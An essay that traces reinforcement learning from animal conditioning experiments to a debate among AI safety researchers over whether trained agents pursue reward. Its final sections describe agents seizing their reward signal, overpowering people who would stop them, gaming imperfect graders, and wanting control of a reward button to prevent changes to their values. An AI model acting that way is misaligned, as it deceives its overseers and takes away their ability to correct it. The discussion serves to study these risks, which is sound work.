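# Thorndike, Pavlov and animal conditioning as the ancestry of reinforcement learning

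## How experiments on animals became reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score for what followed, and shifts toward the actions that score well. No teacher shows it the correct action. Programs of this kind have learned backgammon, Atari games and Go. The field takes its name and several of its core ideas from experiments on animals. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) count these experiments as one of the field's two main roots, along with optimal control, a branch of engineering. The textbook's first edition came out in 1998, a hundred years after the American psychologist Edward Thorndike published his experiments on cats.

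### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

Thorndike shut cats in small wooden "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. A cat could get out only by working the catch, which differed from box to box. In one box it had to press a platform at the back, claw a string and push a bar up or down. At first nearly every cat scratched, bit and clawed at whatever was in reach until it hit on the right movement by accident. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. Over repeated trials the escape times gradually fell, in one example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. According to *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, this gradual decline convinced Thorndike that the cats had no sudden insight into the catch.

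In 1898, Thorndike described learning as a competition between impulses. Pleasure "stamped in" the impulse that opened the door, and the useless ones faded. By 1911 he had generalized this into the law of effect, which states that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and those followed by discomfort become less likely. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

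As Hearst (1999) points out in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, Thorndike's cat learned a bond between a situation and a response. Satisfaction caused the bond to form but was not part of what the cat learned. On this account, a cat put back in the box feels like clawing the string without expecting fish.

Thorndike later gave up the half of his law that said discomfort weakens a response. Around 1930 he let chicks choose among three alleys. One led to a minute with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds of confinement alone. He found that reward strengthened a choice but punishment did little to weaken one, though the punishment was mild compared with the reward. Hearst reports that Thorndike's son, who ran many of the trials, recalled that the chicks often refused to enter any alley after a punishment, and that the scoring left those refusals out. The retraction therefore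 rests on weak evidence, and reinforcement learning has mostly kept both halves of the original law, using negative numbers for discomfort.

The puzzle box also illustrates the field's vocabulary. The cat's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Early in training, the cat scratches, bites and claws; later it nearly always chooses the movement that works. The *outcome* is an event in the world, here escape and a piece of fish. The *reward signal* is a number that a learning algorithm receives at each step and uses to update the learner. A programmer simulating the cat might set this number to 1 when the cat reaches the fish and 0 at every other step. A *value function* is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In the box with three catches, a cat that has pressed the platform and pulled the string needs only one more push to reach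 its meal, so that situation has a high value even though it contains no food.

Policy and reward fit Thorndike's account well, but the value function does not, because the cats in his account do not predict anything. The idea of prediction came from Pavlov's work in Russia.

### Pavlov's dogs and the discovery of blocking

In the puzzle box, the food depends on what the cat does. Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental conditioning. The physiologist Ivan Pavlov studied classical conditioning, in which the animal learns that one stimulus predicts another, and the second arrives whatever the animal does. He started a metronome shortly before giving a dog food. After several repetitions, the dog salivated to the metronome as it did to the food. The word "reinforcement" seems to have entered this literature with the 1927 English translation of his book. Reinforcement means a lasting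 change in the strength of a behaviour, caused by an event that follows the behaviour or is paired with it.

One of Pavlov's assistants took a dog that already salivated to the metronome and showed it a black square, followed by the metronome, without giving it any food. Within ten trials the dog salivated at the square. Psychologists call this second-order conditioning, and it is hard to explain with any theory that says food itself must be the reinforcer.

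Blocking, which Leon Kamin first reported in 1968, contradicted the assumption that an animal will learn to link two events just because they occur close together in time. Suppose a rabbit learns to close its inner eyelid at a tone that comes before a puff of air on its eye. The experimenter then adds a light, so that tone and light come together before the puff, for many trials. When the rabbit is later shown the light alone, it barely responds. A rabbit without the earlier tone training does learn to respond to the light, although the light came just before the puff equally often for both rabbits.

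Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with the idea that an animal learns only when events surprise it. Each stimulus has a strength V, which measures how well it predicts the event to come. After every trial, the strength of each stimulus present changes by the same rule:

change in V = step size × (R − total V)

R is the size of the event that occurred, and total V is the sum of the strengths of all the stimuli present. The part in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what occurred and what the animal predicted. With a step size of 0.5 and R = 1, the error on the first trial with the tone alone is 1, so the tone gains 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the tone gains 0.25. After ten trials the tone's strength is about 0.999 and the error is about 0.001. If the light is then added, it gains half of that error on its first trial, roughly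 0.0005. The tone gains the same amount, which brings the error to zero, so the light gains nothing more. Without the earlier tone training, the error would have been 1 and the light would have gained 0.5 on that first trial.

The rule was influential because it reproduced a seemingly clever behaviour with one line of arithmetic. Sutton and Barto note that it is essentially the same rule that the engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for fitting a machine's outputs to known targets.

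### Learning from the next prediction

The Rescorla–Wagner rule makes the wrong prediction for the black square. On a trial with the square and the metronome but no food, R is 0 and total V is about 1, so both stimuli lose strength. The square ends up below zero, as a sign that food will not come, but Pavlov's dog learned to salivate at the square. The rule treats a whole trial as a single moment, so it cannot represent the fact that the square came first.

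Sutton and Barto's temporal-difference model divides the trial into small steps and computes an error at each one:

error = R + γV(next) − V(now)

Here R is the reward received at this step, V(now) is the current prediction, and V(next) is the prediction one step later. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The learner no longer has to wait for the food to learn, because when its prediction rises from one step to the next, it raises its prediction for the earlier situation.

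The black square example can be worked through with γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.5 and each stimulus treated as one step. Earlier training has given the metronome a value of 1. The square appears with a value of 0, and the metronome follows. No food has come, so R is 0, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the square's value rises to 0.45 because of the metronome alone. When the metronome stops and no food follows, its own value drops from 1 to 0.5. On the next pairing the square's error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.45 = 0. After that the square's value declines, because the metronome's value keeps falling. Animals show the same rise and fall, so experimenters find second-order conditioning hard to demonstrate unless they include an occasional trial with food.

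The temporal-difference model fitted Pavlov's result and also made a prediction about blocking that nobody had tested. Suppose the tone is fully trained, as before, but the new light comes on *earlier* than the tone and stays on with it. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the timing makes no difference and the tone blocks the light. In the temporal-difference model, the light gets credit for the jump in prediction when the already valuable tone begins. With the numbers above, the light gains 0.45 at that moment. Tone and light together now predict 1.45, but the event that follows is worth only 1, so both lose a little. With enough training, the light settles at 0.9 and the tone falls from 1 to 0.1.

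An early version of the model contained this prediction in 1981. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed it in rabbits in 1987 and remarked that other kinds of model had considerable difficulty explaining their data. This is probably the best evidence that the rule captures something about real animals, since the prediction came before the result. But the experiment concerned one reflex in one species, and Sutton and Barto call the model far from perfect. Its behavior depends a good deal on how one assumes the animal represents a stimulus over time, and no one knows how animals do this.

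In the 1990s, several groups noticed that the activity of dopamine-producing neurons during classical conditioning behaves much like the temporal-difference error. According to *A Primer on Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, this finding drew psychology, neuroscience and computer science together. The leading account is still that these neurons signal prediction error, though neuroscientists dispute whether that is all they signal.

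### From the laboratory to the computer

The idea of building the law of effect into a machine is about as old as the computer. In a 1948 report, Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system". When the machine reached a configuration with no prescribed action, it would pick an action at random and record it tentatively. A pain stimulus would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure stimulus would make them permanent. Turing did little more with the idea. Others soon built learning machines, including Claude Shannon's maze-running mechanical mouse and the analog network that Marvin Minsky described in his 1954 dissertation.

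In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a machine for playing noughts and crosses out of matchboxes and beads, with no electronics. It had a matchbox for every position in the game, and the colours of the beads inside stood for the possible moves. To move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result. In reinforcement learning terms, the contents of the boxes are a policy. Adding beads after a win made the moves that led to it more likely in later games, which is what Thorndike meant by stamping in.

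The matchboxes also show why learning from reward is hard. A win strengthens every move in the game, including any blunder that the opponent failed to punish. In a 1961 paper, Minsky called this the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of dividing credit for a success among the many decisions that led to it. Animals face it too. The psychologist Clark Hull had proposed in the 1940s that actions leave traces which fade over some 30 to 40 seconds, and that over longer delays signals for food act as rewards in place of the food itself. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used a similar solution, though Samuel made no reference to animals. The program adjusted its score for the current board toward its score for boards later in the game.

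Then the work largely stopped for over a decade. Barto (2019), in an article also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, blames confusion among researchers, many of whom believed they were studying trial and error when they were studying error correction. In error correction, the machine compares its output with a known right answer. A reward signal only evaluates the output, and its source may not know what would have been better. The two animal traditions differ in the same way. Thorndike's cats learn from evaluation, while the Rescorla–Wagner rule corrects errors against a target supplied by the world.

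Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force, revived the older idea in the 1970s. He proposed that individual neurons are hedonists, each adjusting its connections by a local version of the law of effect. The Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to test his proposal. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher, and Sutton, who had been writing to Klopf about the timing of stimuli in classical conditioning, joined as a graduate student. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson published a system that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, where the only feedback was a penalty when the pole fell or the cart reached the end of the track.

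That system had two parts, an "actor" that chose pushes and learned by trial and error, and a "critic" that used the temporal-difference rule to learn to predict the coming penalty. The actor learned from changes in the critic's prediction, so a push that lowered the predicted penalty was reinforced at once, long before any fall. Neither part would have learned to balance the pole well on its own. The actor learned roughly as Thorndike's cats did, and the critic roughly as Pavlov's dogs did.

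*Policy gradient* methods, a later family of algorithms, stay closer to the law of effect. In the simplest of them, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, the learner acts, adds up the reward that follows, and raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to that sum. It does not need a value function to predict future reward.

### The root without animals

Reinforcement learning comes from optimal control as well as animal psychology. In the mid-1950s, Richard Bellman and others were working out how to steer a system, such as an industrial process, so as to minimize or maximize some measure of its performance over time. In Bellman's central equation, the value of a situation equals the immediate return from the best action plus the value of the situation that action leads to. Dynamic programming, the set of methods for solving the equation, usually works backwards from the end and needs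 a complete description of the system in advance. For the most part it involved no learning, and it did not draw on animal experiments.

Yet the temporal-difference error has almost the same form as Bellman's equation. The error averages zero when a learner's predictions satisfy an equation of that kind, and otherwise shows which way to correct them. Sutton and Barto arrived at their rule through Klopf and the conditioning literature, and understood the connection to Bellman later. Chris Watkins brought the two lines of research fully together in 1989 with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns the value of each action in each situation from experience, without needing a description of the system. The field's modern mathematics therefore comes mostly from control theory, while animal experiments supplied the problem of learning from evaluation alone and a good part of the inspiration for its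 solution.

Sutton and Barto are careful not to overstate how closely reinforcement learning resembles animal learning. Their 1998 preface left connections with other fields "to others or to another time". The 2018 edition adds large chapters on psychology and neuroscience, but they write that they approach the subject as engineers looking for effective methods and do not aim to replicate or explain the details of animal behaviour. The exception is their temporal-difference model of conditioning, which they built to fit animal behaviour. They also give more weight to similarities that arose independently in the two fields than to borrowed ones. This seems right, because a borrowed idea will resemble its source whether or not it is true of animals.

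### Doubts about the law of effect

Some researchers who study animal learning doubt the law of effect itself. In *Deconstructing law of effect*, the psychologist Gallistel argues that the field's vocabulary assumes the law. Experimenters call the rule that decides when food becomes available a "schedule of reinforcement", which assumes that food strengthens the behaviour before it. A neutral name would leave open the possibility that the animal learns when and where food turns up, and acts on what it knows. This doubt is reasonable, because rats can learn a maze without reward and will press a lever less once the food it delivers has become repellent to them.

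John Staddon's complaint concerns where behaviour comes from. B. F. Skinner had given pigeons food at regular intervals regardless of what they did, and they developed odd rituals. He called these "superstition" and explained that food had happened to follow some movement and strengthened it. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the experiment and found more order than accident would produce. One set of activities appeared just after each delivery, and a different response took over toward the end of the interval and lasted until the food came. They concluded that a theory of learning needs two sets of principles, one for how a situation produces suitable behaviour before any reinforcement, and one for how reinforcement then eliminates most of it. They compared this to evolution, where natural selection can act only once there is variation.

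The law of effect explains how unsuccessful actions are eliminated, but not where the actions come from. Thorndike's cats chose among the things a confined cat does by instinct, which happened to include clawing. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies which actions are available in each situation and how the learner explores them. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this and say that a good choice of actions can make learning radically easier.

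In *On Choice and the Law of Effect*, Staddon also argues that cumulative records, which show each response as it occurs in real time, are a natural but neglected starting point for understanding how behaviour changes. Skinner and his followers used such records to compare how different rules for delivering food affected an animal's rate of lever-pressing. The textbook acknowledges that reinforcement learning models of these experiments are not well developed.

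## What an animal learns from a reward

A hungry rat presses a lever, a food pellet drops, and over the following days the rat presses more often. The law of effect describes this change, but at least three kinds of learning could produce it. The rat might have formed a mere habit, so that seeing the lever triggers a press. It might have learned that pressing brings a pellet, and press because it wants one. Or it might want the reward signal, the event in its brain that the pellet triggers, and want the pellet only as a way to get that signal.

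All three rats would behave alike during training, so an experimenter has to change something to tell them apart. If the pellets become disgusting, a rat that presses only out of habit will continue for a while, but a rat that wanted pellets will stop. If the experimenter offers the brain signal without a pellet, only a rat that wants the signal has a reason to prefer it.

Thorndike thought that an animal learns only a habit, which includes nothing about the reward, and that most human learning works this way too. In one experiment that Hearst describes, Thorndike asked people which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were the same length, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot. He excluded anyone who noticed the pattern. The others insisted they were judging length, yet they chose the card with the inkblot more and more often. Researchers now doubt many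 results of this kind, because it is hard to establish what a person has noticed.

### Learning a maze without food

The first serious evidence against Thorndike's view came from a maze experiment that Blodgett published in 1929. One group of rats found food in the goal box from the beginning. The other group found the box empty and appeared to learn little. Once Blodgett put food there for them too and they found it, they quickly caught up with the first group. If reward had to build each link between a junction and a turn, these rats should have had to learn the maze almost from scratch. Blodgett concluded that they had been learning the maze all along but had no reason to use what they knew until there was food. Psychologists call this latent learning.

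Edward Tolman, the psychologist most closely associated with such results, explained them with a "cognitive map". In his account, a rat exploring a maze learns which place follows which, with or without reward, and can later use the map to plan a route, even one it has never taken. Tolman also noticed that rats often stopped at a junction and looked back and forth before choosing. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reports that the rats that did this more learned better, and that the hesitation faded with practice. Tolman took the fading as a sign that the rats had stopped using the map.

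Rats also remember facts about a reward that they have no use for at the time. In another experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, one group of thirsty rats pressed a lever for water and another group pressed it for a salt solution. Later the experimenters deprived both groups of salt and let them press again, but the lever now delivered nothing. The rats that had earned salt solution pressed more, though they had not needed salt when they were learning. Habit alone cannot explain this, because a habit contains no record of what the lever delivered.

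Maze experiments are a poor way to settle the question, however, because rats may have special abilities for finding their way around, or may simply approach places they associate with food. Psychologists therefore turned to levers, because pressing a lever has no natural connection with food.

### Making the pellets nauseating

The standard test is outcome devaluation. The experimenter makes an outcome worthless after training, then checks whether the trained action declines before any relearning. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. They then removed the lever and injected the rats after they ate with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Some rats received the injection after eating the food they had worked for, and others after eating the free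 food. After three sessions, the rats refused the food paired with nausea.

The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it produced nothing. Some rats now disliked the food they had earned by pressing, and others disliked the free food. The first group pressed less, and Sutton and Barto report that the difference was there from the start of the test. No rat had ever pressed the lever and then felt sick, so nausea could not have directly weakened the link between lever and press. A general dislike of the place cannot explain the difference either, because both groups had been ill. The rats seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

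Earlier attempts at the experiment had all failed. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that they used interval schedules, in which a press pays off only after some time has passed, much as a flower needs time to refill with nectar. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of paying off. On a ratio schedule, income rises in step with effort:

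pellets per minute = chance of a pellet per press × presses per minute

If one lever press in ten delivers a pellet, a rat that speeds up from 20 presses a minute to 40 gets 4 pellets a minute rather than 2. If instead a new pellet becomes available about every 30 seconds, the rat gets roughly 2 a minute at either speed.

In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared the two schedules twice, first matching the chance that a press would produce food and then matching the number of pellets per minute. Both times, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule, so rats that receive the same amount of food can differ in whether they press out of habit or because they know what pressing produces. Perez and Dickinson argue that a rat learns what its pressing achieves by experiencing more food when it presses faster.

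Longer training has a similar effect. In 1982 Adams devalued the pellets for some rats that had made 100 rewarded presses and for others that had made 500. Pressing fell sharply in the rats with less training, but devaluation had little effect on those with more, which if anything pressed harder.

### Stored values and planning

Reinforcement learning has two families of algorithms that behave much like Adams's two groups. A *model-free* learner acts from stored habits or values, while a *model-based* learner plans with a model of what its actions lead to.

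Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference with a maze in which a rat makes two turns. If the rat first goes left, the goal boxes at the next junction are worth 0 on the left and 4 on the right. If it first goes right, they are worth 2 on the left and 3 on the right, so the best route is left, then right.

After many runs, a model-free learner has a value for each turn at each junction. The first left turn is worth 4 and the first right turn is worth 3, because those are the values of the best boxes they can lead to. At every junction, the learner picks the turn with the higher value and needs no record of what lies beyond that turn. A model-based learner knows where each turn leads and what is in each box, and it finds the best route by simulating every route.

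Now suppose the experimenter cuts the 4 to 1 and places the rat directly in that box, so that it discovers the change without running the maze. The planner updates one entry in its model. Going left now yields 1 at best and going right yields 3, so it goes right on its next run. The model-free learner has made none of the turns, so its stored values stay as they were. With a step size of 0.5 and no discounting, a Q-learning program that always takes the larger value would go left three more times:

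| Run after the change | Value of first left turn, before the run | Value of first right turn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | left |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | left |
| 3 | 3.25 | 3 | left |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3 | right |

The first run lowers only the value of the second turn, from 4 to 2.5. That drop reaches the first turn one run later.

Model-free learning is still useful because it takes little computation. A planner can answer almost any question about the future if it has enough time, but an animal often has to act quickly. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise called the successor representation. A learner that uses it stores how much time it can expect to spend in each later situation, and separately records what each situation is worth. In the example above, it would go right at once, because it only has to replace the 4 with a 1 in its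 record of what each situation is worth. It would adapt slowly if the experimenter rearranged the corridors. So a rat that passes the devaluation test has kept some information about the outcome, but it need not have planned anything.

In 2000, Donahoe and Burgos argued that model-free processes can account for the devaluation results. Sutton and Barto describe the planning explanation as widely accepted but acknowledge that some psychologists reject it. The control group in the 1981 experiment makes a model-free explanation harder, because illness after the other food did not have the same effect. Such an explanation would have to depend on something specific to the food the rat had earned. It would also have to explain why the effect disappeared after 500 presses.

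### Why habits take over

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals both plan and use stored values, and that the brain follows whichever process is likely to be more accurate at the time. Early in training that is planning, which chains together short-term predictions, such as which corridor follows a left turn. An animal can learn these from little experience. Stored values are predictions about the whole run, so they take longer to become accurate. But planning still leads to errors after long practice, because the animal's model is imperfect and some possibilities have to be ignored to save time. Eventually the stored values become more reliable, and habit takes over.

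This fits Adams's result, and also how rats behave when the rules keep changing. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which rats earn food by turning left, turning right or alternating, and the experimenter switches the rule without warning. With practice, the rats settle into a fixed path and stop hesitating at the difficult junctions. After a switch, the hesitation returns, then fades again as they learn the new rule.

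The two kinds of control also seem to depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain sensitive to the outcome of their behaviour even after long training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part form habits early. Dolan and Dayan think the two systems probably operate at the same time and compete for control, which is close to what Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed.

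The schedule experiments are harder for this theory to explain. Perez and Dickinson object that reinforcement learning accounts treat the chance that an action will produce a reward as a main determinant of goal-directed behaviour. In the 1983 experiment, that chance was the same on both schedules, yet the animals formed a habit on only one of them. A full theory would need to account for how the animal judges its own influence over the food, as well as for how much practice it has had.

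It is also unclear how well the rat results apply to people. Dolan and Dayan describe two human studies with similar results. Valentin and colleagues gave people moderate training on two actions that earned different foods, then let them eat one of the foods until they wanted no more. People then cut back on the action that had earned that food. Tricomi and colleagues compared short with extensive training, and only the people with extensive training kept responding for a food they no longer wanted. But de Wit and colleagues later reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining. People certainly have habits, so the failures may reflect the laboratory tasks more than human learning. Still, they make it risky to assume that a few hundred extra repetitions will make a person's deliberate action automatic.

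### When instinct displaces rewarded behaviour

Some trained animals behave in ways we would not expect from either habit or a desire for food. Keller and Marian Breland used the methods of the conditioning laboratory to train animals for zoos, shop displays and television commercials. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, Breland and Breland (1961) report that they had conditioned over 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success, but the article is about the failures.

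The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to drop coins into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up a coin but had trouble letting go, and rubbed the coin against the inside of the box before releasing it. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing got worse over time even though it earned no food, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

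They also trained pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food after every four or five. The pigs worked quickly at first. Over weeks or months they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might take ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and one worked so slowly that it did not get enough to eat. Making the animal hungrier did not help. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift", because the intruding behaviour was always something the species does naturally to get food, such as rooting in pigs or rubbing and washing prey in raccoons.

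Carrying the coin had led to food, so the law of effect predicts that the pig would carry it more. A pig that knew the bank delivered food and wanted that food should also have hurried. Staddon and Simmelhag see these cases as closer to Pavlov's kind of conditioning. In their view, the coin regularly comes before food, so the pig begins to treat it like food. Another of the Brelands' cases supports this reading. Chickens in a cage learned to pull a loop that swung a toy bat, and food arrived when the ball hit the back fence. When the Brelands removed the cage, the chickens chased the ball and pecked at it, though they had never been able to reach it before and so had never been rewarded for pecking it.

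For this reason many researchers now add a Pavlovian system to the systems for habit and planning. Mugan and colleagues describe it as having a small stock of innate actions that learned cues can set off. The Brelands called their cases "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", which goes too far if the theory includes Pavlov's work. Their evidence is also informal. They report only a handful of their many cases, with few counts and no control groups. But the problem returned in pig after pig, and the animals got less food because of it. Training with a reward can bring out behaviour that the reward never strengthened and that interferes with earning it.

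### The pellet and the reward signal

None of these experiments shows whether an animal wants the reward signal itself. Devaluation can distinguish a rat that presses out of habit from one that presses to get the pellet. But a pellet that has become nauseating presumably no longer triggers the same signal in the brain, so a rat that wanted the signal would also stop pressing. Sutton and Barto's maze has the same limitation. The planner compares the rewards it expects from each box, and as long as each box keeps its reward, we can't tell from the planner's turns whether it is pursuing the contents or the reward number.

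Sutton and Barto distinguish a reward from a reward signal. In everyday speech, a reward is something in the world, such as a pellet, that an animal works to get. The reward signal R in their equations is a number, which they compare to a signal inside the brain. A pellet can trigger that brain signal, but so can a memory or a hallucination.

James Olds and Peter Milner came close to arranging this in 1954. They found that electrical stimulation of certain areas of a rat's brain was an extremely powerful reward, and rats would press a lever for it frequently and for long periods. The rats may have wanted the signal, or the stimulation might only have stamped in the habit of pressing, as Thorndike thought food did. Later work found that the most effective sites excite dopamine pathways. If bursts of dopamine activity carry prediction errors, the current may have acted as a prediction error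 that didn't shrink as the rat learned to expect it, so it kept strengthening whatever the rat had just done. Better evidence of wanting would be a rat that used what it knew to seek out the stimulation in a new way, before the current had reinforced the new action.

A further difficulty with animals is that they may have no single reward signal to want. Sutton and Barto think it unlikely that a brain has one master reward signal like R. They suggest treating R as a summary of signals from many brain systems that assess what is good or bad about the animal's situation. A reinforcement learning program receives a single number as its reward, so it is easier to say what pursuing the signal would mean for a program than for a rat. Researchers have begun to test language models for something like this pursuit.

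## The argument that reward is not the optimization target

Sutton and Barto write that a reinforcement learning agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward" it receives in the long run. If this is literally true, an agent clever enough to discover that its reward signal comes from a memory cell or a person pressing a button should take over the cell or the button and give itself the maximum reward for as long as it can. Researchers call this wireheading, a word that recalls the wires in Olds and Milner's rats.

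In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that this inference is a mistake. Turner, an AI safety researcher, had written a PhD thesis on the theory of reinforcement learning and had once made the same inference.

### Why a capable agent might seize its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues for expecting wireheading, starting from how an agent would learn what its goal is. In its example, a magic box has a screen that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, and an agent receives the number as its reward. The agent has no other instructions, so it has to work out from experience what makes the number rise.

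Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward depending on either the number on the box or the number that reaches the camera. A curious agent could find out which by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If its reward goes to 1, its reward no longer depends on the state of the world, so the best plan is to keep the card there and stop anyone from taking it away.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the six assumptions behind this argument. The agent must be good at forming and testing hypotheses about its goal, must not start with a strong bias toward the explanation its designers intended, and must lose little by experimenting. It must also have some way to overpower the people who would stop it, and be capable enough to find that way and succeed. Cohen accepts that an agent interested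 only in its next few rewards would not behave like this. Even so, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe above 35%.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that maximizing reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, such as perception and learning. An agent could acquire those abilities because they earned reward and then use them to pursue something else, so this claim differs from the similar-sounding one that a trained agent seeks reward. Turner at first treated the article as an example of the mistake, but later admitted misreading part of it.

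### What Turner claims

Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Of the three rats in the earlier example, this is the one that wants the brain signal and would take it without the pellet.

Turner makes three claims, which can be accepted or rejected separately. The most modest is that reward is not a trained agent's goal *by definition*. A number that drives the training does not settle what the resulting agent pursues. Turner also claims that a reward function works more like a schedule for shaping the learner, and does not express a goal at all. The boldest claim is a prediction that systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue the reward signal, though they may care about it somewhat, as many people care about pleasure.

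### What one update does

The case for all three claims begins with the mechanics of policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which adjusts the policy by this rule:

change = step size × reward × gradient of log probability

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, with scores a and b. It chooses A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so the action with the higher score is more likely. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.50. The gradient measures how much the log probability of the chosen action would rise if a score rose slightly. When the learner picks A, the gradient is 0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's. With a step size of 1 and a reward of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 0.88, a reward of 0 would have left it unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27.

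Reward is only a multiplier in this calculation. The learner chose A before any reward arrived, and the rule works even if the policy never receives the reward as an input. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", since "reward" suggests something pleasant that any agent would want.

Turner illustrates the argument with a person eating pizza. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Most of those thoughts are about pizza and friends, so the person comes to care about both. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward might strengthen that thought instead, and Turner accepts that someone could become a reward optimizer this way.

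Turner does not mention Thorndike, but the policy gradient rule closely resembles Thorndike's "stamping in". Reward makes an action more likely without becoming part of the policy, just as satisfaction was not part of what Thorndike's cat learned.

The parallel fails in large neural networks. Thorndike's bond links one situation to one response, whereas an update to a network changes connections that many of its computations share, including any that predict or plan. Turner first wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. Because that is not true in general, Turner corrected it in November 2022 to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The rule therefore shows that a policy can earn reward without representing it, but a large network might still learn to represent it.

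Cohen's reply to Turner on Hear This Idea concerns agents that have to discover their goal as they go. An agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another must learn what counts as success in each. It has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could then interfere with what it observes. Information about reward is therefore an input to such an agent. The two-action learner shows only that some agents do not receive this input.

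### Whether a reward function states a goal

Many researchers think reward does express goals. The lecture slides *Reward 2022* (2022) quote the "reward hypothesis" of Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected total of a number the agent receives. On this view, a designer who gives a robot a reward of 1 for a tidy room and 0 for a messy one has stated a preference for tidy rooms.

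The two-action learner shows why Turner disagrees. Suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0, and the designer then adds 10 to both. A is still better by 1, so the stated preference has not changed. But if the learner tries B first, it receives 10, and one update raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.99995. It may not try A again for thousands of steps.

Averaged over many first tries, both versions push the policy equally hard toward A, and engineers routinely subtract a typical reward before each update to reduce this kind of accident. So designers can still use reward to describe what they want, but whether the learner ends up pursuing the same thing depends on what it tries and in what order. Designers also often use reward as a training aid, as in reward shaping, where they give extra reward for partial progress that they don't value for its own sake.

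### Whether training selects for reward-seekers

Training keeps whatever earns reward, but Turner argues that this does not guarantee an agent that cares about reward. He compares training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to pass on their genes.

The analogy refutes the guarantee, but it is weak evidence about what is likely. Cohen points out on Hear This Idea that evolution has been too slow to adapt people to a world with sperm banks. A reinforcement learning system with a model of the world can simulate such new situations and train on them in advance. In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano added that human brains do much besides learn from reward, so we can infer little from human motives about what reward alone would produce.

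Turner has another answer that does not depend on evolution. Suppose an agent earns reward in training only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. An agent that wants to reach the goal, one that wants to reach red things and one that wants reward will all earn the same score, so selection does not favour the one that wants reward.

This works only if reward always matches success at the task during training, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. If an automated grader misjudges 2 tasks in 100, rejecting the right answer and accepting a wrong one, an agent that always does the task properly earns 98 points, while an agent that gives the grader whatever it accepts earns 100. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, made the same point about human ratings, arguing that an AI can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Real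 graders make mistakes, so this is probably the most serious objection to Turner's prediction.

Turner replies that an agent will come to care about something else first. A robot that already cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing its reward button would reinforce button-pressing, and that it would then put away less trash. So it leaves the button alone. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead. The reply is plausible for a button, because pressing it is an obvious and drastic step, but less convincing for a slightly faulty grader. With such a grader, the agent's motives could shift a little with each task, and no single step would look like a threat to them.

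The reply is not entirely reassuring either. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

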